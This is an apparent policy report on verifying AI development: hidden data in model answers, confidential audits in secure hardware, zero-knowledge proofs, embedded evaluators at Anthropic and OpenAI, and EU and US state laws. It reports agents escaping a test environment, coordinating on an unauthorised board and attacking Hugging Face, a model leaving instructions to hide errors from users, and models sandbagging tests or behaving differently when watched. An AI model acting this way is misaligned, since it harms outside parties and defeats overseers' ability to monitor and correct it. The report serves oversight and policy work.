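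An operator violating a treaty would know the seed, since it uses the seed to produce the answers. At 0.030 bits per token, a fully used site with 200,000 chips could send out a terabyte of hidden data in about eight days, compared with under three days at 0.1 bits. Monitoring more than 250 answers might expose the hidden data, unless it caused no more mismatches than the test allows.

### Testing a model without seeing it

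To check a rule about a model's dangerous skills, a developer and an auditor could run a confidential test in a TEE. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works in four steps:

1. A TEE starts up with published software and signs an attestation, so both sides can check what it will run.
2. The developer sends it the encrypted model, the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions, and the TEE releases a single score.
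3. It signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.
4. When customers later use the model in another TEE, each answer comes with a signed statement that the tested model produced it.

Without the last step, a developer could have one model tested and offer customers another.

The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud, in TEEs based on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Schnabl and colleagues compressed Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, to 4 bits per weight so that it would fit into memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and compared it with the uncompressed model on an AI chip.

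| | Compressed model in the TEE | Full model on an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

At these speeds, a million-token test would take more than six days in the TEE and less than an hour and a half on the AI chip. Running it in the TEE would also cost about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect AI chips with their own TEEs to reduce the overhead to about five times. The lower score is more worrying, because a compressed model might stay below a danger threshold that the full model would exceed.

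Both sides also have to trust the TEE's maker. They could run the test in TEEs from several makers and compare the scores, but then a flaw in any one TEE could leak the model or the questions. A signature also can't show that the model performed as well as it could, and researchers have found that models can deliberately underperform in tests.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The operator carries out a computation and produces a short zero-knowledge proof that it followed the agreed steps. Anyone can check the proof within seconds without learning the secret inputs, so the verifier would not have to trust a chip or repeat any work.

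For a neural network, the operator first publishes a fingerprint of the weights to commit to using them. The operator then writes the computation as a very large set of equations and answers random challenges to show that it knows numbers that satisfy all the equations. An operator who had changed the computation would almost certainly fail a challenge.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews what existing systems can prove. A proof of inference shows that the committed model produced a given answer. A proof of training shows that each step used the committed data and weights and updated the model correctly. Other systems prove only a property of the training or the finished model, such as that the developer added noise to protect people's privacy, as promised, or that the model performs as claimed on inputs chosen by an auditor. Testing the finished model in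 this way takes the same amount of computation however long the training took, but it reveals little about how the developer trained the model.

The figures in the table come from each system's developers. They are only roughly comparable because the developers used different hardware and settings. Low-rank fine-tuning means training a small add-on while the original weights stay fixed.

| What the proof covers | Size of model (weights) | Time to produce the proof |
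|---|---|---|
| Inference: one pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| Inference: a whole generated text | 124 million | About 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per token |
| Training: one step of low-rank fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Property: promised privacy noise | Up to 11 million | 0.3 to 8.5 seconds per training example |
| Property: performance on one 512-token input | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

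One vendor claims to prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single Nvidia H100. Xia and colleagues point out that this figure comes from a company blog post that was not peer reviewed. If independent researchers confirm it, operators could feasibly prove samples of their ordinary answers.

None of the systems in the review has proved a full training run of a large model. Proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If full training had the same overhead, proving a run that used 30,000 chips for three months would take another three months on 30 million chips, more than Epoch AI counts in the world. The overhead would probably be higher, since full training changes all the weights.

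Generating a proof takes so many computing resources partly because it has to account for every intermediate number. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, the software used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fitted on one chip only by handling one layer at a time. Another reason is that AI chips get their speed from low-precision multiplication, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic, often with 256-bit numbers.

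Sampling would reduce the computing time needed for proofs. Proving 300 random fine-tuning steps, at up to 249 seconds each, would take one chip about 21 hours, provided the operator had committed to the data and weights of every step beforehand. But faster proofs would not replace compute accounting, because a proof of one computation can't rule out another that the operator never declared.

### What cloud services support now

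Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling deployed models, using evidence from four vendors. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. The ratings measure whether the technology exists, not whether anyone has turned it into a check that a regulator could rely on. Ansari also found that this readiness depends on the cooperation of the company serving the model. None of the 20 would be adequate against a state that ran a model itself and tried to deceive the verifier.

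Customers can already check open-weight models by repeating answers at a temperature of zero. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, also lets them set the seed. Cloud companies rent out TEEs, so an auditor and a willing developer could run a small confidential test today. Customers don't have the weights of closed models, so they have to rely on the developer to check its own service or let a verifier in.

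## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested finished or nearly finished models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a company with access to its non-public systems. They can verify claims that can't be checked with sensors or proofs, such as whether a company's safety tests cover the models its own staff use. But the company decides how much they may see, supplies nearly all of that information, and decides whether they may return.

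### What each kind of access can establish

An evaluator can show that a released model has a skill by sending it prompts. Failing to get a dangerous answer proves much less, because the company's filters may have blocked it or a better prompt might have worked. Selected testers have had more access than this. OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyber attacks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on safety, that testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the versions it was considering for launch.

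Checkpoints can show how a behaviour developed. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator with only the finished model might catch it hiding an error, but could not tell when this began or what in the training had rewarded it. An evaluator with checkpoints can run the same test on each and then examine the training data from when the results changed. An evaluator with the weights can also run the model without its outer safeguards, train it further to bring out skills it normally refuses to use, and study the activity inside it.

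To learn how the company uses the model, the evaluator needs access to staff, code and internal records. Suppose the company claims that software monitors every action of the AI agents that work on its own systems. To check this, the evaluator would need a list of the agents, the monitor's code, records of its past alarms, and an interview with someone who knows which teams are exempt. Interviews are valuable partly because they lead to records the evaluator would not have known to ask for.

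Internal records would also help evaluators check a company's claims about training. An evaluator who could read a cluster's job records might find a run above 10^26 operations that the company had left out of its declaration. If the run took place on a cluster those records didn't cover, the evaluator would probably never learn of it without a count of the company's chips.

### AI Assurance Levels

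Brundage and colleagues describe a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each higher level involves deeper access and takes more time, from a limited audit at AAL-1 to continuous checking at AAL-4.

| Level | What the auditor works from | What the audit can rule out | Advice in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company supplies about particular systems | Faults that show up in those systems, but not a hidden training run | Baseline for all frontier developers |
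| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | False claims that the company's own records contradict | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Long and deep access, with few assumptions | Undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that allows for deception | Any deception large enough to matter to the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

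Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the highest level in current practice. Reaching the upper two levels would require research and trials, since an auditor who doesn't trust the company's records needs other evidence, such as data from the sensors and compute accounting that researchers are still developing. A customer or an insurer might accept AAL-2, but a rival state would want at least AAL-3.

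Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, non-profits that evaluate frontier models, helped write the paper, so they have some interest in promoting deeper audits. The paper also places the best existing work, including their own, on the lowest level.

To protect secrets, they suggest letting only some of the auditors see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the auditors may not read. An investigation in the summer of 2026 gave some idea of how reliable such summaries are.

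### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills in a supposedly closed environment. Between 11 and 13 July, agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

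OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examine its internal records. They spent two days on site and returned twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. METR published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

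Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had about seven seconds for each of those items. The researchers therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, missing key details or very hard to understand.

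Investigators can measure this kind of error by checking a random sample of summaries against the original records, but three people with six days on site had little time to do so.

The investigation established the scale of the attack but not exactly why it happened. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Greenblatt conceded that researchers lack good methods for understanding the aims of many AI agents working together. More days on site would have helped the investigators with their reading, but probably less with working out the agents' aims.

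A report on one incident also couldn't show how many others there had been. It later emerged that OpenAI's agents had attacked a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and websites of US government agencies. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by people who support AI whistleblowers, OpenAI kept at least one of these incidents quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. An evaluator who is invited only to study a breach that the victim has already announced can't look for such cases, because that requires standing access to incident records.

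### Reviews and a trial run

Evaluators had seen some companies' confidential material before the attack. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research. METR published two versions of each review because Anthropic was revising its reports, and added an appendix describing its review process and how the versions differed.

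Such a review starts from the company's own argument, so it may overlook a risk the company never considered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was broader. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering). They also described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the public report could include non-public facts only with the companies' approval. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

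METR and Redwood also each embedded one researcher at OpenAI in a trial from 21 July to 11 August. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

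OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose any removals. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether a finding was missing because the evaluators hadn't made it or because OpenAI had cut it.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Altman called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea" the same day and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then signed the White House's voluntary accord, which includes a promise to work with outside auditors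 or evaluators.

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space, and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, which means making models act as their developers intend. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic may ask it to remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

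UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without permission. The lowest tier is for narrow reviews, such as those by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and Anthropic must approve their publication. Results from this tier deserve more caution, since readers may see only those Anthropic was happy to release.

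Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators are meant to see the unpublished material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison makes Anthropic's arrangement look weak, because large banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Six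 people probably can't audit the whole company, but they can investigate a few important claims thoroughly, provided they choose which ones. Bank examiners also have legal powers, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. They have different tasks:

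- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring system.
- Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve.
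- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little independent evidence.

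Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) shows how evaluators can divide a vague question into claims that they can check. The question is whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo will look for subversion in four places: the incentives in training, the results of demanding tests, the records of OpenAI's internal use, and the models' reasoning, where it will check whether a monitor could detect such plans. A good result in one would not make up for a bad result in another. For instance, if the reasoning were unreadable, records of internal use that showed no subversion would be weaker evidence that the models don't attempt it.

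Apollo and Transluce have published their terms in some detail, so those terms can be compared with METR's at Anthropic. The entries on OpenAI's internal messaging come from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who spoke to NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
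|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools broadly comparable to those of the company's risk teams | Code, data, training results and checkpoints for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as to colleagues | Staff chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers approved by OpenAI, according to Mother Jones |
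| Internal messaging | Only the general promise of comparable tools | None | None |
| Duration | Began in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
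| Right to explain the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is a clear improvement on the summer trial because readers will at least know if OpenAI refuses something important. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. A company's newest models run inside the company first, often with wide access to its systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. If Transluce found that such a model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, the public would not learn this from Transluce's report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still find out, because it receives the full findings. The committee also hears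 disputes about access that OpenAI's executives have not resolved.

METR will have less access at OpenAI than it asked for. In October, it proposed a method for assessing the worst that a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. Ideally, it wrote, evaluators would have the same kind of access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than this. METR will be able to set its own priorities, run tests on checkpoints, and see transcripts and monitoring records from the chosen run. This should be enough to find misbehaviour, but to establish the cause, METR might have to change part of the training and run it again, which would require the wider access it proposed.

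### Criticism of the OpenAI programme

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. He still welcomes the assessments, since nobody forced OpenAI to allow them. OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement leaves out Altman's stronger pledge and suspects that the company is retreating from it.

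Much of the criticism concerns conversations with staff. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee worried about safety might then prefer to say nothing. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that evaluators without access to the company's Slack messages cannot see what staff tell each other. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

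Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. The rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken about another team's work, but it also gives OpenAI a say over evidence that would be awkward for it. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but this won't tell readers much because Apollo can't say what the fact is.

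Critics also object to the assessors' narrow scope. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, answered that the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for current safety claims. OpenAI added that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

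Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI can approve the members of some assessment teams. Transluce says OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is hard to avoid when assessors will see unreleased models. Transluce could guard against misuse of this power by reporting how many people OpenAI rejected and on which grounds.

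### The dismissed researchers

On 1 October, two days after signing the accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his statement). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

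Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still access because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI said that an investigation had confirmed that all three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. OpenAI has not published evidence for this, and the researchers have offered only their own word, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

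The three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid. They asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor what models do. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. Korbak had feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Six weeks later the company signed a new agreement with METR, although for less than METR had proposed.

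Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals could make its staff more cautious with evaluators. An employee who can't tell which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may avoid all but the most formal conversations with them. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, agreed with the evaluator in advance, would reduce this risk and give the company a clearer basis for disciplining staff who break them.

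### First results

By late November, the programmes had produced little public work. On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's new access, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to letting AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation. An evaluator with access to a company can therefore publish findings that alarm people outside it.

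OpenAI's new programme has produced nothing comparable, and its assessors had only just signed their agreements. Transluce's six-week period will end in mid-January 2027 at the earliest. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't answer.

### Who pays the evaluators

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid offending it. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face report. Transluce and its staff are not accepting payment from OpenAI for their work there, although it provides the computing power, devices and desks. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company they assess or depending on it financially.

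An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the company for access. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in 2027, and OpenAI can decline. A company might not invite an evaluator back after a harsh report, even if nobody there ever gives that as the reason. Public reporting of refused requests offers some protection, and so does having several evaluators at the same company, because it would be harder to drop one quietly.

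Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but as a possible buyer, OpenAI still has an unusual kind of influence over the firm that examines its models.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose all financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also want funders to urgently look for ways to pay auditors without going through the company being audited. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and waiting periods.

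Few organisations can do this work, so the same ones appear repeatedly. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and is now assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. Working with both helps it compare them, but also adds to a concern Soni and Mehraj mention, that evaluators might carry secrets from one company to a rival. If METR made a mistake, hardly anyone else would have enough access to notice. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a scheme to accredit auditors and an independent body to inspect their work, so that the sector can grow quickly without lowering its standards.

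### What a clean result predicts

Even a well-funded and independent evaluator can miss behaviour that appears later. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has just under a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. If a company gives its agents a million tasks a month, the behaviour would occur about 100 times. The evaluator would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, and each test would have to be realistic enough to provoke it.

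In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested or watched. A model that recognises tests may pass all of them and still misbehave in ordinary use, so adding more tests will not help. Records of internal use are better evidence because they show what agents did during real work, and Apollo and METR will both have some of these records. Their value depends on the monitoring system that produces them, so the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in the summer also affect how far the records can be trusted.

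Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. A new release or a serious incident would also trigger a fresh review. Transluce's public report will cover only models that OpenAI has released, and by the time it appears, OpenAI's staff will probably be working with newer ones.

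## Laws and official powers to check AI companies

METR can examine Anthropic's models only as long as Anthropic allows it. A law can require a company to answer an outsider's questions and punish it for false answers. The European Union and several American states have passed such laws, but most of the requirements concern documents that the company writes itself. Of these laws, only the EU's gives officials the right to test a model.

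### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The risks developers must address include cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

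Outsiders can't always tell which models are above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained with 9.7 × 10^24 operations, which is 3 per cent below the threshold, but the margin of error in such estimates is much larger than 3 per cent. The Commission would have to ask DeepSeek for the actual figure.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It has four powers:

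1. Request information. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. Test the model. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Their access can extend to source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out.
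3. Order changes. The Commission can tell the developer to reduce a risk or, under Article 93, to withdraw the model from the EU market.
4. Impose fines. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion.

These powers cover documents and models. They don't include a right to search a data centre or count its chips.

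Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The Code asks them to have qualified independent evaluators test each model for systemic risks. An evaluator needs expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, and adequate information security. A company may skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few organisations do this work.

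Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, describes outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 of the act requires model evaluations but doesn't say that an outsider must carry them out. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that its own tests are enough, and no court has yet settled the point.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq, one group went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

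On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. In those cases, requiring the companies to report can't give the Commission the missing information.

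The Commission may open formal investigations of both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg and relayed by the Greek news site Newsit. Officially, the Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

A formal case would test the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, but Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the companies successfully argued that the exemption applied, the Commission would have little authority over models that exist only inside a company, which are often the most capable ones.

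### What the American states require

Illinois, New York and California have similar laws for frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In Illinois and New York, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

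A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send officials, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and reports.

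| | European Union | Illinois | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | SB 315 | RAISE Act | SB 53 |
| Training compute above which the main duties apply | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Who receives the reports | AI Office | Emergency management agency and attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
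| Outside check | Evaluators under the voluntary Code; tests by the AI Office | Annual audit from 2028 | None required | None required |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $1 million for each violation |

The 72-hour deadline applies to few events. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that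 makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York uses the same definitions.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have counted only under the fourth definition, if at all. OpenAI could have argued that its agents deceived nobody at the company, or that a catastrophe was no more likely as a result. State officials might then have learned of the attack from the newspapers, as the Commission learned of other cases.

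The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars large developers from developing or running a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Illinois requires a similar statement every year, also from January 2027. Neither law requires developers to list their models, chips or training runs.

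New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement that was in earlier drafts of the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Officials there will receive companies' own reports with no independent check. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

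### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the rules on frameworks, reports and truthful statements. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor. The auditor is entitled to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

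The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor must also explain its methods and the kind of information it reviewed. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The company chooses what to redact, within legal limits, and even state officials are entitled only to the redacted version. They can see the company's reasons for each redaction but can't easily check them. The legislature could fix this weakness with little difficulty, since the law already exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests.

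The audit also mainly checks whether the company follows its own framework. If the framework sets a high danger threshold, a company can pass the audit with a model that a stricter framework would have stopped. However, a weak framework would at least be public, and critics could compare it with other companies' frameworks.

### Who may audit

Illinois sets a fairly general standard of competence for auditors. An auditor must follow accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

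California has more detailed rules for auditors, although it doesn't require the audits. AB 1405, signed in September 2026, creates a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the AI controls needed to comply with state law without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the rules on independence:

- Auditors may not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though ordinary payment for the audit is allowed.
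- They may not audit a system or control that they helped to build or run.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while auditing it.
- Nobody may audit work for which they had material responsibility as the company's employee in the previous 12 months.

An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor could take a job there the day after the audit ends, without the waiting period that Brundage and colleagues recommend. The prospect of a well-paid job at the company can influence an auditor even if no one has mentioned one.

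Registration is weak evidence of competence, because applicants take no examination. They submit only contact details, any certifications, a description of their services and the procedures they use. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary skills, and the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of the new rules on independence. Those standards are well established, but accountants wrote them without considering models that behave differently during testing.

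The registry's rules require every audit report to describe its limitations, including material gaps in the auditor's access. This requirement addresses a problem that arose at OpenAI in the summer. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

A companion law, SB 813, sets a higher standard for "independent verification organisations". The state must publish the criteria for this title by 1 January 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), they will cover technical staff, methods of assessing risk, conflicts of interest and independence from the company's control. The state can withdraw the title for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

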